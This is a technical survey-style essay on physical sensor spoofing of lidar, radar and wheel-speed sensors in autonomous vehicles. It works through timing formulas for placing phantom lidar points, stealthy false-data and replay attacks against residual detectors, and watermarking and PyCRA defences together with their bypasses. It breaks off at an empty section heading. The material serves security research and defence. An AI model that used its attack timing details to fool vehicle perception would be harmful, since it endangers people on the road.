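# Sensor spoofing timed to the sensor: how injected signals deceive learned perception models

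## How sensors measure, and where a false signal can enter

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false physical signal, such as light, radio waves or sound, that it registers as a real measurement. Researchers have done this to microphones, drone gyroscopes and medical devices, and self-driving vehicles have become one of the main test cases. These vehicles sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. A neural network then detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the data. If someone at the roadside can add the right light at the right moment, the vehicle may brake for a nonexistent car or fail to brake for a real one.

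How much an attacker can achieve depends on timing. A lidar fires a pulse, accepts light for a very short time, and fires again. The longest range among the nine models compared in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on lidar (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), is 300 m. To detect a wall at that distance, a lidar has to keep its receiver open for about two microseconds. A false pulse that arrives during that interval can become a point in the scene, and its arrival time determines where the point appears. An attacker who knows the schedule can therefore place points where he wants them. Without the schedule, he can still do damage, mostly by scattering false points or masking the real ones.

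### The measurement chain

The survey paper *SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a sensor as a short chain of components. A transducer, such as the photodiode in a lidar, turns a physical signal into an electrical one. Amplifiers and filters clean up the electrical signal, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples it, recording its value at set moments as numbers. A passive sensor only receives signals; a camera, for example, collects light from the sun or a street lamp. Active sensors, such as lidar, radar and ultrasonic parking sensors, send out their own signal and measure the echo.

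The rest of the chain is mostly software. The lidar computes a 3D point from each echo, and the points from one scan make up a point cloud. A camera produces an image. A learned detector, a neural network trained to locate objects, turns the point cloud or image into a list of boxes around the objects it detects. Vehicles with sensor fusion combine data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, before or after detection. A planning module then picks a path around the boxes, and a control module converts the path into steering and braking.

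In the usual design, no stage checks where the signal came from. Yan and colleagues call the electronic half of the pipeline a "chain of blind trust" because each component treats its input as valid. In their survey of attacks on self-driving vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) find the same trust in the software half, where planning relies on perception being right and control relies on planning. Encryption doesn't help much. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that cryptography can protect the digital link between sensor and computer but cannot authenticate the measurement itself, so a false distance can be signed and encrypted like a true one.

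Yan and colleagues also give the problem a compact mathematical form. Write x₁ for the physical signal at the transducer, n for the ordinary noise at each component, and f for what the whole chain does to them. The sensor's reading is

y = f(x₁, n).

An attacker emits physical signals aᵢ, each aimed at component number i. A signal couples into its component by some route hᵢ and arrives there as extra noise a′ᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ), so the reading becomes

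y = f(x₁, n + a′).

His task is to find the emission a that makes the reading equal a value ŷ of his choice:

a = g(ŷ, k, x̃₁, x̃₀).

Here k is the attacker's knowledge of the sensor, x̃₁ is his own measurement of the real physical signal, and x̃₀ is his measurement of x₀, the signal an active sensor sends out. A passive sensor has no x₀. Anyone who records a lidar's pulse learns when the lidar measures and what waveform it accepts in return, which makes copying easy. But the lidar's designers can vary x₀ unpredictably and have the sensor check that the echo varies to match. A camera that relies on sunlight can't run this challenge-response test because it doesn't control the light.

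The number i marks where the false signal enters. Most of the attacks that Yan and colleagues collected enter at or before the transducer, such as laser light into a lidar or ultrasound into a parking sensor. A wire behind the transducer can also act as an unintended antenna, and Foo Kune and colleagues used this in 2013 to inject a voice signal into a Bluetooth headset by radio. PhantomLidar, a similar attack on lidar from 2025, injected 16,000 points by electromagnetic interference, according to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for lidar detectors under attack.

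The analog-to-digital converter at the end of the electronics also has a weakness that depends on timing. When it takes F samples per second, a tone of frequency f can produce the same numbers as a tone of frequency F − f. At 1,000 samples per second, a vibration of 990 Hz can look the same as one of 10 Hz. Attackers have used this effect, called aliasing, to control the readings of motion sensors with sound waves. Sampling at random times makes this attack harder, for the same reason that firing at random times makes a lidar harder to spoof.

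General taxonomies of sensor attacks are mostly based on hardware flaws, so some of them fit a well-timed laser pulse badly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cover only "out-of-band" attacks, which use signals outside the sensor's intended channel or frequency range. They leave out attacks that send a lidar, radar or sonar its own signal back, because those depend on arriving before the true echo and exploit no imperfection in the hardware. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in a later *SoK*, divide the flaws into two classes. In an "out-of-range" attack, the signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency. In a "cross-field" attack, it is of the wrong physical kind, like the modulated laser light that a microphone can register as sound. A copied lidar pulse of ordinary strength fits neither class, since the receiver is designed to accept such pulses. Yan and colleagues'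 taxonomy does include it, and their table shows that lidar spoofing needs no step that reshapes the signal inside the electronics, so a better amplifier would not prevent it.

### From time to distance

A lidar of the common type computes distance as

d = ct/2,

where t is the time between the departure of the pulse and the arrival of the echo, and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 m per nanosecond. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 ns thus means a surface 30 m away. The direction of the point comes from the sensor's record of where that laser was pointing when it fired. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, a 2026 paper on a spoofing-resistant lidar chip, states the resulting weakness plainly: any light that arrives in the receive window is indistinguishable from a legitimate echo.

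Suppose an attacker stands 50 m from the lidar. His simplest option is a relay attack, in which he captures the sensor's pulse and sends it back with a delay. The pulse takes 167 ns to reach him and the returned pulse takes another 167 ns, so even with no delay the lidar computes a point at 50 m. Any delay he adds moves the point farther away, by 15 m per 100 ns, so relaying alone cannot place it closer than 50 m.

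A phantom at 10 m is a different matter. The lidar places a point at 10 m when light arrives 67 ns after firing. The attacker's light takes 167 ns to cover the distance, so it has to leave him 100 ns *before* the lidar fires. In general, for an attacker at distance D who wants a point at distance d, the pulse must leave at time (2d − D)/c, counted from the moment of firing. With D = 50 m this gives:

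| Wanted distance of the false point | When the attacker's pulse must leave |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 ns before the lidar fires |
| 25 m | as the lidar fires |
| 40 m | 100 ns after the lidar fires, 67 ns before its pulse reaches him |
| 50 m | as the lidar's pulse reaches him |
| 65 m | 100 ns after the lidar's pulse reaches him |

For anything nearer than 50 m, the attacker must act before he receives the pulse, so he must predict it.

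Attackers can predict when many lidars will fire because the pulses follow a regular schedule. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reported the first false lidar points that lay closer than the spoofing device. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker can capture one pulse and use it to time an attack on the following firing cycles. Because the firing sequence is consistent, the attacker can choose which false points appear. The choice of shot sets a false point's angle, and the signal's timing within that shot's receive window sets its range.

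By the same formula, a timing error of 1 ns moves a false point by 15 cm. An error that is the same for every shot shifts the whole phantom object nearer or farther without changing its shape, while one that varies from shot to shot scatters its points into a cloud. Timing randomisation exploits this scatter by varying the sensor's firing moments so that an outsider cannot predict them. A random spread of 100 ns smears a predicted point over 15 m. This does not stop a relay that answers each pulse as it arrives, though such a relay can only place points at or beyond its own distance. Ultrasonic sensors require much less precision from the attacker because sound travels at about 340 m/s, so an error of 1 ms moves a point by only 17 cm.

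### The kinds of attack

An injection attack makes a non-existent object appear in the sensor's data, while a removal attack makes a real object disappear from it. Removal is possible with lidar because a lidar has no positive signal for empty space. Kim and Kaur (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that a lidar treats a pulse that doesn't come back as the absence of an object, whatever the real reason. An attacker who masks the true echo, or gets the sensor to discard it, therefore makes an occupied stretch of road look empty.

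Guesmi and Shafique add two outcomes to this pair. In a "translation", the system misses the object at its true position and reports it somewhere else, so one attack produces both a miss and a false detection. In a "miscategorisation", the system detects the object but mislabels it.

Attacks also differ in whether they are timed to the sensor. In a synchronised attack, the signals follow the sensor's measuring sequence, as in the 10 m example. An asynchronous attack doesn't follow that sequence. The attacker may, for instance, flood the lidar with pulses at a much higher rate than its own, so that some land in every receive window. He gives up control over the shape of the result but no longer depends on the sensor's timing. Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) used an asynchronous method of this kind to attack vehicles' position-finding software, because it gets past the timing randomisation in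 modern lidars.

Whether synchronised or unsynchronised spoofing works better depends on the sensor. Automotive radar sweeps its frequency instead of timing a single sharp pulse, and *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports significantly better results against it when the attacker never synchronises. On lidar, synchronising lets the attacker put false points in chosen places.

### What the attacker has to know

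To synchronise an attack with a lidar, an attacker needs its scan pattern, which is the order and rhythm in which it fires in each direction. This pattern is rarely secret. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) observe in *You Can't See Me* that rotation speed and firing sequence are constant and that manufacturers often publish them in the datasheet. Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker can in any case buy a sensor of the same model and study it.

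The attacker has to detect the lidar's light in real time to learn its current scan state, which is the point it has reached in its scan pattern. The datasheet does not contain this information. Detecting the light is often the least reliable step in the attack. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on outdoor experiments by Sato and colleagues, note that a removal attack triggered this way does not start on scans where the attacker's receiver misses the pulse.

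Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. White-box attackers know the network's architecture, weights and training data; black-box attackers know none of this and can at most observe inputs and outputs; grey-box attackers know part of it. Researchers disagree about how to classify lidar spoofing. Khan and colleagues conclude from the 48 studies they surveyed that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar rely on white-box assumptions. Zhang and colleagues call the same family of lidar attacks black-box because it needs only public scan patterns and no access to the model.

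I think the two positions are closer than they look, because a single scale from white-box to black-box mixes knowledge of the sensor with knowledge of the network. A lidar spoofer must know a great deal about the sensor, but he needs to know the network only to compute the smallest or most effective set of false points for it. If he replays something shaped like a car, any competent detector should recognize it as one. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), for example, which attacks a vehicle's estimate of its own position, assumes an attacker who knows the route and the lidar's specifications but has no access to the software or the sensor data.

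The 2026 chip paper assumes that the attacker knows the structure of its defence and lacks only the random parameters that the lidar picks for each shot. This is a fair standard for other defences too, since one that fails once an attacker has read its patent offers little protection.

### What a learned detector computes

The detector receives a list of points, each with three coordinates and often an intensity, the strength of the return. Kim and Kaur list the difficulties with such data: the points have no fixed order or grid, their density varies across the scene, and parts of every object are missing because the lidar measures only the side facing it.

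Neural networks process point clouds in a few ways. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small boxes and summarise the points in each, for example by average height and point density, so that ordinary convolutional networks can process the grid. PointPillars, a common target in attack studies, condenses the cloud into a flat pseudo-image and uses image-recognition methods to find objects in it. Other detectors project the points into a bird's-eye view. PointNet takes the raw points, runs the same small network on each one, and merges the results with an operation that doesn't depend on their order, such as taking the maximum.

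In each case, the detector outputs a set of 3D boxes, each with a confidence score and, if the detector handles several classes, a label. Researchers judge whether a box is correct by its "intersection over union" with the true box, which is the volume the two share divided by the total volume they cover. A box counts as a hit when this ratio and the confidence score both exceed set thresholds. Injection studies use the same ratio to compare predicted boxes with the phantom's planned box. In *ATLAS*, an attack succeeds if the ratio is at least 0.7 for any predicted box. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It depends on the threshold, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

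The input gives each point's coordinates and intensity, but not whether the light really travelled to an object and back. The network learns from training which arrangements of points tend to be cars, and its score measures how well a new arrangement fits those patterns. Any defence that depends on the origin of the light therefore has to act before the point cloud is created or infer the origin from the geometry.

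### Other ways to fool the same network

Much of the work on fooling neural networks leaves the sensor alone. In a digital adversarial example the attacker edits the data in the computer. Guesmi and Shafique give a typical recipe for point clouds: shift each point xᵢ of an object by a small vector δᵢ, chosen to minimise

L = L_adv + λ · Σ‖δᵢ‖².

The first term is large while the detector still finds the object with good overlap and high confidence, so minimising it suppresses the detection. The second term keeps the shifts small, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker uses the network's gradients to find the solution, which normally requires white-box access, and also needs a way to write into the vehicle's memory. A spoofer needs neither, but can physically place points only along directions in which the lidar fires, in limited numbers per scan, and as precisely as the spoofer's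 timing allows.

An attacker can also place a specially shaped or printed object in the scene, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The sensor records the object correctly, and the error arises in the network. Xiao and colleagues therefore exclude such physical adversarial examples from their taxonomy. Attacks that use light are harder to classify. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared patterns, projected by laser, that a camera detects but people cannot see. These patterns exploit the sensor's response as well as the network's.

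Mirrors are a borderline case for lidar. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid out mirror sheets that return almost no light to the lidar, which created false "shadows" in the point cloud. At 10 m, these shadows misled the detectors PointPillars and SECOND-IoU in up to 100% and 98% of physical trials, respectively. This isn't spoofing in the sense used here, because nobody sent the lidar a signal, but the measurements were wrong before they reached the network.

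Spoofing and adversarial objects also have different practical trade-offs. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware hidden inside lidars, argues that spoofing needs precise aiming, tight synchronisation and continuous interaction with the sensor, all hard to sustain against a moving vehicle. It also argues that adversarial objects have limited spatial reach and depend on the particular model. These objections are reasonable, though making outside attacks look weak helps the paper's case for its own attack from inside the sensor.

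### What "no anomaly" can mean

Yan and colleagues distinguish spoofing, in which a sensor delivers wrong readings that seem legitimate, from denial of service, in which a jammed sensor delivers nothing usable. Spoofed readings could look wrong at any of several places in a vehicle, so an attack that passes at one place can fail at another.

The sensor itself may raise a fault flag. The standard example is a saturation monitor, which raises an alarm when the strength of the incoming signal exceeds a threshold. This can catch an attacker who blinds the receiver with a strong beam. Jamming also tends to change the density of the point cloud abruptly. A false pulse of normal strength that arrives in the normal window causes neither saturation nor an abrupt change in density, but raising no flag is only the weakest sense in which an attack can go unnoticed.

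Further along, the system may run a residual test. The residual is the difference between what the sensor reports and what the system's model predicted, and a large one sets off an alarm. The test is therefore unlikely to catch a false reading that changes over time just as the model predicts.

A consistency check tests whether the reported objects obey physical rules. A solid car 10 m ahead should hide the road behind it, leaving a shadow in the point cloud, and should move between scans as a car would. A phantom object can pass every other check and still fail this one because there is no solid object to block the light.

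A detector's confidence score does not test for attacks, but people read a high score as a sign that all is well, and planning software may act on it. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, at least 20% of phantom detections scored above 0.7 for most detectors and injection settings. A simple cut-off on the score would have let these phantoms through, even if they had no shadow.

The confidence score is not useful even as a hint of a removal attack, because a detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no box and therefore no score.

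## Secret test signals, and attackers who answer them in time (2009 to 2017)

The residual test comes from control theory, where engineers have used it since the 1970s to find broken sensors. Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker tries to make false data look normal. From 2009 on, researchers worked out which false data passes the test. Their main defense was to have the system add a secret random signal and check that the measurements respond to it. By 2015 researchers had extended this idea from industrial plants to active sensors, and a year later a South Korean group showed how an attacker could respond to such a signal before the sensor takes its next sample.

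### The residual and its alarm

Take a car that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Its controller contains a model of how the gap changes when the car brakes or accelerates. At every time step k, a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for combining a model with noisy measurements, predicts the next radar reading. The residual is the measurement minus the prediction:

r_k = y_k − ŷ_k.

Noise alone makes some residuals large, so the controller needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Most research uses the chi-squared detector, which *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) sets out. For a single sensor, it computes

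z_k = r_k² / Σ,

where Σ is the variance of the residual in a healthy system, and raises the alarm when z_k exceeds a threshold α. (With several sensors, Σ becomes a matrix and z_k = r_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ r_k.) If the noise is Gaussian, z_k follows a chi-squared distribution, so the engineer can calculate exactly how many false alarms a given α will cause.

With one sensor, a threshold of 6.6 gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, or about one every ten seconds at ten measurements per second. Drivers would not tolerate that, so a real system needs a higher threshold or has to add up z_k over many steps. A higher threshold lets larger false readings go undetected, and adding over many steps can delay the alarm. Even at 6.6, a false reading that shifts the residual by one standard deviation triggers the alarm only about 6% of the time.

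### False data that the model could have produced

An attacker can do much better than hide in the noise. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed this in 2009 for electric power grids, where an operator has more meters than unknowns and can check the meters against each other. Write the readings as y = Hx plus noise, where x is the state of the grid and H is a matrix that follows from its layout. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits best and looks at the residual y − Hx̂. Now the attacker picks any false change c and adds Hc to the readings. The best estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

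(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂.

The false change cancels out of the residual. For example, suppose 100 units of power flow into a junction, and 60 and 40 flow out. If the attacker raises the first two readings by 10, the meters show 110 in and 70 and 40 out, so inflow still equals outflow. Lowering the threshold doesn't help because the residual hasn't changed. But the attacker has to know H and control every meter that the change affects.

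In a system that changes over time, an attacker can also copy the statistics of the residual. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes a linear attack in which a malicious sensor multiplies the residual by a matrix and adds noise, both chosen to keep the covariance the same. The simplest such attack flips the residual's sign. A Gaussian residual with mean zero has the same distribution after the flip, so the alarm rate does not change, but the filter corrects its estimate in the wrong direction at every step.

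An attacker can mount a replay attack without a model, by recording the sensor during normal operation and playing the recording back during the attack. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, recount that the Stuxnet worm did this at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, looping 21 seconds of recorded sensor values while it drove the centrifuges fast enough to tear them apart.

It isn't obvious that a recording should pass. The filter's predictions depend on its current state, which differs from its state at the time of the recording. Mo and Sinopoli worked out in 2009 when this difference matters. At each step, the gap between the two states gets multiplied by

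(A + BL)(I − KC),

where A and B describe how the system evolves and responds to commands, C describes what the sensors measure, and L and K are the gains of the controller and the filter. If this matrix is stable, the gap dies out. With a single number of 0.5 in its place, the gap would fall to 0.1% of its original size in ten steps, and from then on the residuals would look healthy. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the chi-squared detector completely useless in this case. If the matrix is unstable, the gap grows and any long replay gives itself away.

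Smith's covert attack (2011) gives the attacker access to both the commands and the measurements, as does the attacker model in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016). Smith's attacker adds a signal to the commands, uses a model to compute its effect on the system, and subtracts that effect from the measurements. The controller then receives exactly the readings it would have received without the attack. Someone with a laser at the roadside can't do this because he can't send commands to the brakes, but malware inside the vehicle might be able to.

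### Secret noise in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's defence against replay was to have the controller add a little random noise to each command, a technique now known as physical watermarking. The command becomes

u_k = u*_k + Δu_k,

where u* is the command that the controller would normally give and Δu is the noise. The controller knows the noise and includes its effect in the prediction. Real measurements contain the effect of today's noise, whereas a recording contains that of last week's, so under replay the residuals grow.

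*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) attributes the method's power to this independence between the new noise and the recording, which keeps the detection rate above the false-alarm rate. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) notes that the watermark leaves the residuals unchanged in a healthy system, so it causes no extra false alarms. It does make control worse, because it deliberately makes the system's commands slightly wrong.

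The watermark noise has to be random so that an attacker who knows how it is generated still can't predict its next value. *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) instead computes a test signal from the system's output and estimated state. This makes the residuals grow very large under replay, but an attacker who knows the exact model and the generator's structure can cancel the signal.

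Satchidanandan and Kumar took on a stronger opponent than a recording, namely a sensor that lies at will. Their simplest system has one state x, which evolves as

x[t+1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] + w[t+1],

with noise w of variance σ_w². The controller sees only the sensor's report z. Without a watermark, the sensor knows which command each report will produce, because it knows the control policy. It can therefore ignore the real system, simulate a copy with invented noise, and report the copy. The controller has no way to notice, since the invented noise could have been the real noise.

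With dynamic watermarking, the controller adds secret noise e of variance σ_e² to each command. Everyone may know its distribution, but nobody else knows its values. The controller takes each new report and subtracts what the previous report and the ordinary command would lead it to expect. In an honest system, the remainder is the watermark's effect plus the system's own noise, with variance b²σ_e² + σ_w². If the controller subtracts the watermark's effect too, the variance should fall to σ_w². It checks both values. With b = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ_e² = 0.25, various sensors would give these results:

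| What the sensor reports | Variance before subtracting the watermark (should be 1.25) | Variance after subtracting it (should be 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| A simulation without any watermark | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| A simulation with an invented watermark | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| A simulation with its noise turned down to 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show why the controller needs both checks, since each of these sensors passes one of them.

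A sensor that adds a distortion v to real measurements also fails in the long run. It can pass both checks only if v is uncorrelated with the watermark e. But the sensor measures only the sum of the watermark's effect and the noise w, and can't separate them, so v must then be uncorrelated with w too. The distortion therefore adds its own variance to the total, and the sensor passes only if that added variance is zero. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both checks, its distortion has an average power of zero, and that in a stable system the mean-square difference between its reports and the truth is also zero.

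These are averages over infinite time, and a phantom car that lasts half a second has zero average power over infinite time. Detection over a short period is a matter of statistics. In the example, telling a variance of 1.25 from one of 1.00 with any confidence takes around 300 measurements, or half a minute at ten per second. A stronger watermark would be quicker but costs more. For a linear controller with gain f, the long-run variance of the state is

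(σ_w² + b²σ_e²) / (1 − |a + bf|²),

so the watermark in the example makes it 25% larger.

The proof also assumes that the commands reach the system unaltered. Smith's covert attacker breaks that assumption and passes both checks. He leaves the watermark alone and subtracts only the effect of his own commands from the reports, so they still contain exactly the right amount of secret noise. An attacker who can read the watermark as the controller applies it also goes undetected, because he can include it in his simulation.

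Watermarking is also harder to use in a self-driving car, because the watermark leaves a trace only in quantities that respond to the car's commands, such as its speed and position. Later researchers did apply dynamic watermarking to autonomous vehicles, and *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) cites work of this kind. But a pedestrian who steps off the kerb doesn't respond to the car's commands, and the model has no reason to predict him, so his unexpected appearance in the sensor data doesn't show that he is fake. With an active sensor, the secret can instead go in the signal that the sensor sends out.

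### PyCRA and the silent emitter

PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), first published in 2015, switches the sensor's emitter off at random moments. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) is the extended version. Its motivating example is the wheel-speed sensor of an anti-lock braking system. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, false readings at one rear wheel made the car skid off the road.

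The method relies on the passivity of whatever the sensor measures. A wheel or a wall sends nothing back unless the sensor sends something first. The sensor multiplies its normal signal A(t) by a random switch u(t) that is either 1 or 0:

B(t) = u(t)·A(t).

When u drops to 0, the echo should die away. If the receiver still picks up a signal, someone else must be sending it. To avoid detection, an attacker has to watch the emitter and stop transmitting when it stops, but his hardware needs some time τ to react, and he can't predict the random timing. Shoukry and colleagues let him have unlimited computing power and know the whole scheme. They assume only that he can't touch the sensor or the measured object and that τ is greater than zero.

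Real emitters don't stop instantly either. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 ms to fade, but the sensor's own signal took 15 times as long and might have hidden it. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal will fade, subtracts the prediction from what the receiver measures, and averages the squared residual over the silent period. This is the chi-squared test again, applied within a single sensor. In the example, the attacker's extra 2 ms of signal pushed the residual over the threshold.

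The extended version adds a "confusion phase". After each silence, the emitter resumes at a reduced amplitude A/β, then returns to full strength at a second random moment. The attacker has to detect that the emitter has resumed to know when to restart his attack, and a weak signal takes longer to detect in noise. If he restarts too early, he transmits into the silence, but if he waits to be sure, the sensor gets some clean measurements. Shoukry and colleagues prove that dividing the amplitude by β multiplies his delay by β², so a signal at a tenth of the amplitude delays him a hundred times as long.

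They also prove that an attacker who accepts only a tiny probability α of resuming too early has only a tiny probability of noticing the return within any fixed delay. Their example sets α = 10⁻⁹ and gives the second probability as 10⁻⁹ too, which is more exact than the theorem supports. The theorem compares the two only on a logarithmic scale as α shrinks, so they could differ by a large constant factor. The attacker's risk of exposure still adds up over many silences. At 1% per silence, 100 silences would expose him with a probability of at least 63%.

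For the experiments, they built a magnetic wheel-speed sensor around a toothed ring from a Mazda RX7 and added a second coil to simulate the attacker. The true signal was at 71 Hz, and the false one swept from 60 Hz to just over 400 Hz. Over more than 30 runs, they varied how long the attacker took to stop. When the receiver took 10,000 samples per second, PyCRA could reliably tell attacked signals from normal ones only if the attacker took at least 500 to 700 µs to stop. At 30,000 samples per second, 100 to 200 µs was enough. They argue that any coil strong enough for this attack takes much longer than 200 µs to switch off.

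PyCRA can also identify which part of a signal is false, because the true frequency fades during a silence as the model predicts, while the false one lingers. In more than 90 further runs, the sensor usually identified the false frequency if the attacker took 10 to 15 ms to stop, and it kept reporting the right wheel speed during the attack. In a separate test on a reader for contactless tags, PyCRA detected every eavesdropping antenna that was close enough to pick up the exchange, because such an antenna draws energy from the signal.

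Shoukry and colleagues expected the method to work on ultrasound, radar and optical sensors too, but they tested it only on magnetic sensors and tag readers. In their wheel-speed tests, at both sampling rates, it detected attacks reliably only when the attacker's signal lingered for roughly three to seven samples. A magnetic coil is slow enough to meet that condition, but a light source can be much faster, so the method may miss attacks on optical sensors.

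### The race between two samples

In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) added PyCRA's test to a drop counter, which uses a beam of infrared light to count the drops in a medical infusion, and bypassed the test completely with cheap hardware. A digital receiver measures only at set moments, so an attacker who notices that the emitter has switched off can avoid detection by stopping before the next sample.

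According to a course summary of KAIST's *Sampling Race*, the attacker must be able to detect the drop in the emitted signal, and his delay must be shorter than the victim's sampling interval. In the experiment, his delay could be as low as 2.8 µs. The summary compares this with an interval of 5 µs, or 200,000 samples per second, a rate Shoukry and colleagues had mentioned for high-end microcontrollers. The confusion phase doesn't help the victim, because each silence begins with an easily detected drop from full strength.

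How badly this damages PyCRA depends on when the silence starts. Suppose a receiver takes a sample every 100 µs, as in the slower of the two wheel-speed settings, and the attacker needs 5 µs to stop. If the silence starts at a uniformly random moment, his leftover signal covers 5 µs out of each 100 µs interval. The chance that a sample falls into it is

5/100 = 5%.

After 60 independent silences, the chance of at least one such sample is

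1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

But if the silence always starts just after a sample, the attacker has already been quiet for 95 µs when the next sample is taken, so repeating the test will never expose him. Digital sensors are naturally built with this timing, because the same clock usually drives the emitter and the receiver. PyCRA's equations use a single counter, t, to number both the switching moments and the samples.

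The bypass therefore always works against a sensor that switches in step with its sampling. It works only some of the time if the sensor switches at truly random moments. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with the published delay of 2.8 µs, facing a 5 µs sampling interval, would have a 56% chance of being detected at each randomly timed silence. A faster attacker would be harder to detect. With a delay of 0.5 µs and samples every 100 µs, the sensor would need about 600 silences to expose the attacker with 95% probability, and it measures nothing useful during any of them.

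Even these figures are slightly too favourable to the defence, because they hold only if a single contaminated sample sets off the alarm. PyCRA's chi-squared version averages over the whole silence, which dilutes one bad sample among many good ones, and a lower threshold would cause more false alarms. The receiver also can't treat everything it picks up just after the emitter stops as an attack, because true echoes are still arriving. Light from a wall 300 m away keeps arriving for another 2 µs.

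Shin and colleagues concluded that no effective, robust and general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. In its summary, KAIST suggests shielding the sensor or adding sensors of other types. Shielding suits a drop counter better than a lidar, which needs a clear view of the road.

A pulsed lidar can go silent by skipping a shot, which means opening its receiver without firing. This gives the defender an advantage over the attacker that the drop counter does not, because an attacker who wants a phantom nearer than himself has to send his pulse before the lidar's pulse reaches him. However fast he reacts, he has already sent it by the time he could notice a skipped shot. The test does not catch a relay attacker, who transmits only when a pulse reaches him and so produces no false echo when the lidar skips a shot.

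### Silences in a moving car

Silencing the radar has a clear drawback in adaptive cruise control, because the car keeps moving while the sensor is off. Kapoor (2017), in *A Spatio-Temporal Approach to Mitigate Automotive Radar Spoofing Attacks*, simulated one car following another, with PyCRA running on the following car's radar. PyCRA detected the attack, but the gap between the cars still fell below the safe distance, because in Kapoor's model PyCRA raised an alarm but did not replace the false readings.

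Dutta and colleagues had tried to solve this problem earlier in 2017. After an alarm, their method uses the error seen during the silence to estimate the true distance from the false readings. According to Kapoor, it works for short attacks but becomes less effective as an attack continues. The method gives older data less and less weight and gets no new evidence of the error between silences, so its estimates gradually drift toward the false readings. More frequent silences would supply that evidence but leave the car without measurements more often.

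Kapoor's own design splits the radar into several beams that differ in direction and frequency, and never silences two frequencies at once. The radar therefore always has some view of the road, and it can drop the beams that fail the test and use the rest. In simulations of one car-following model, its distance estimates during attacks were about six times as accurate as those of the earlier methods, which Kapoor implemented himself. Spreading the silences over several beams does not hinder an attacker who can follow each beam and stop transmitting between two samples.

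### What unpredictable timing guarantees

Distance bounding gives a firmer guarantee because it relies on the speed of light and assumes nothing about the attacker's electronics. It grew out of a problem with contactless cards and car keys. A car with keyless entry unlocks when it can communicate with its key, on the assumption that the key is nearby. Researchers unlocked a car and drove it away by relaying radio signals between the car and its key, which was several hundred metres away. Ranganathan (2016), in *Physical-layer Techniques for Secure Proximity Verification and Localization*, notes that such a relay works whatever encryption the two devices use, because the attacker forwards the messages without needing to understand them.

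In a distance-bounding protocol, one device sends an unpredictable challenge, and the other has to answer immediately. The first device measures the time t until the answer arrives. Since the answer depends on the challenge, it can't be sent before the challenge is received, and neither signal can travel faster than the speed of light, c. The answering device is therefore at most ct/2 away. An attacker between the two devices can add delay, which makes the answering device seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer.

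The guarantee depends on the signal. Ranganathan showed that attackers can shorten the distance measured by ranging systems that use chirps, which are long pulses whose frequency changes steadily. The attacker identifies a long symbol from its first part and begins to answer before the rest arrives. A challenge should therefore be short, or unpredictable until its end.

A lidar can use only the timing half of this protocol, because a pedestrian just reflects light and can't compute an answer from a secret as a car key can. Shin and colleagues point out that an active sensor can't predict what response it should get from the object it measures, and that its signal reaches the attacker as well as the object. But an attacker who can't predict the pulse still has to guess or wait for it, and if he waits, he can't place a point nearer to the lidar than he is. Lidars that vary their firing times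 and newer chips that mark their pulses rely on this limit.

However, an attacker 8 m from the lidar can place a phantom at 10 m by receiving each pulse and sending back a copy about 13 ns later. The copy arrives when a real echo from 10 m would and carries any random mark the sensor put on the pulse, so the sensor can't reject it for arriving too early or lacking the mark. Blinding, in which the attacker's light overwhelms the true echo, doesn't depend on the lidar's schedule, so unpredictable timing can't recover the echo.

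## From false laser points to false vehicles (2015 to 2020)

Early experiments on automotive lidar were limited because relay attacks can only place false points beyond the attacker. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers progressed from creating a false wall far down the road to creating a false car a few metres from the bumper. Part of this progress came from better lasers, which raised the number of false points on one popular lidar from ten to about 200. A nearby car returns about 2,000 points, and researchers made up for the shortfall by studying the detector.

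### False walls and a row of ten points

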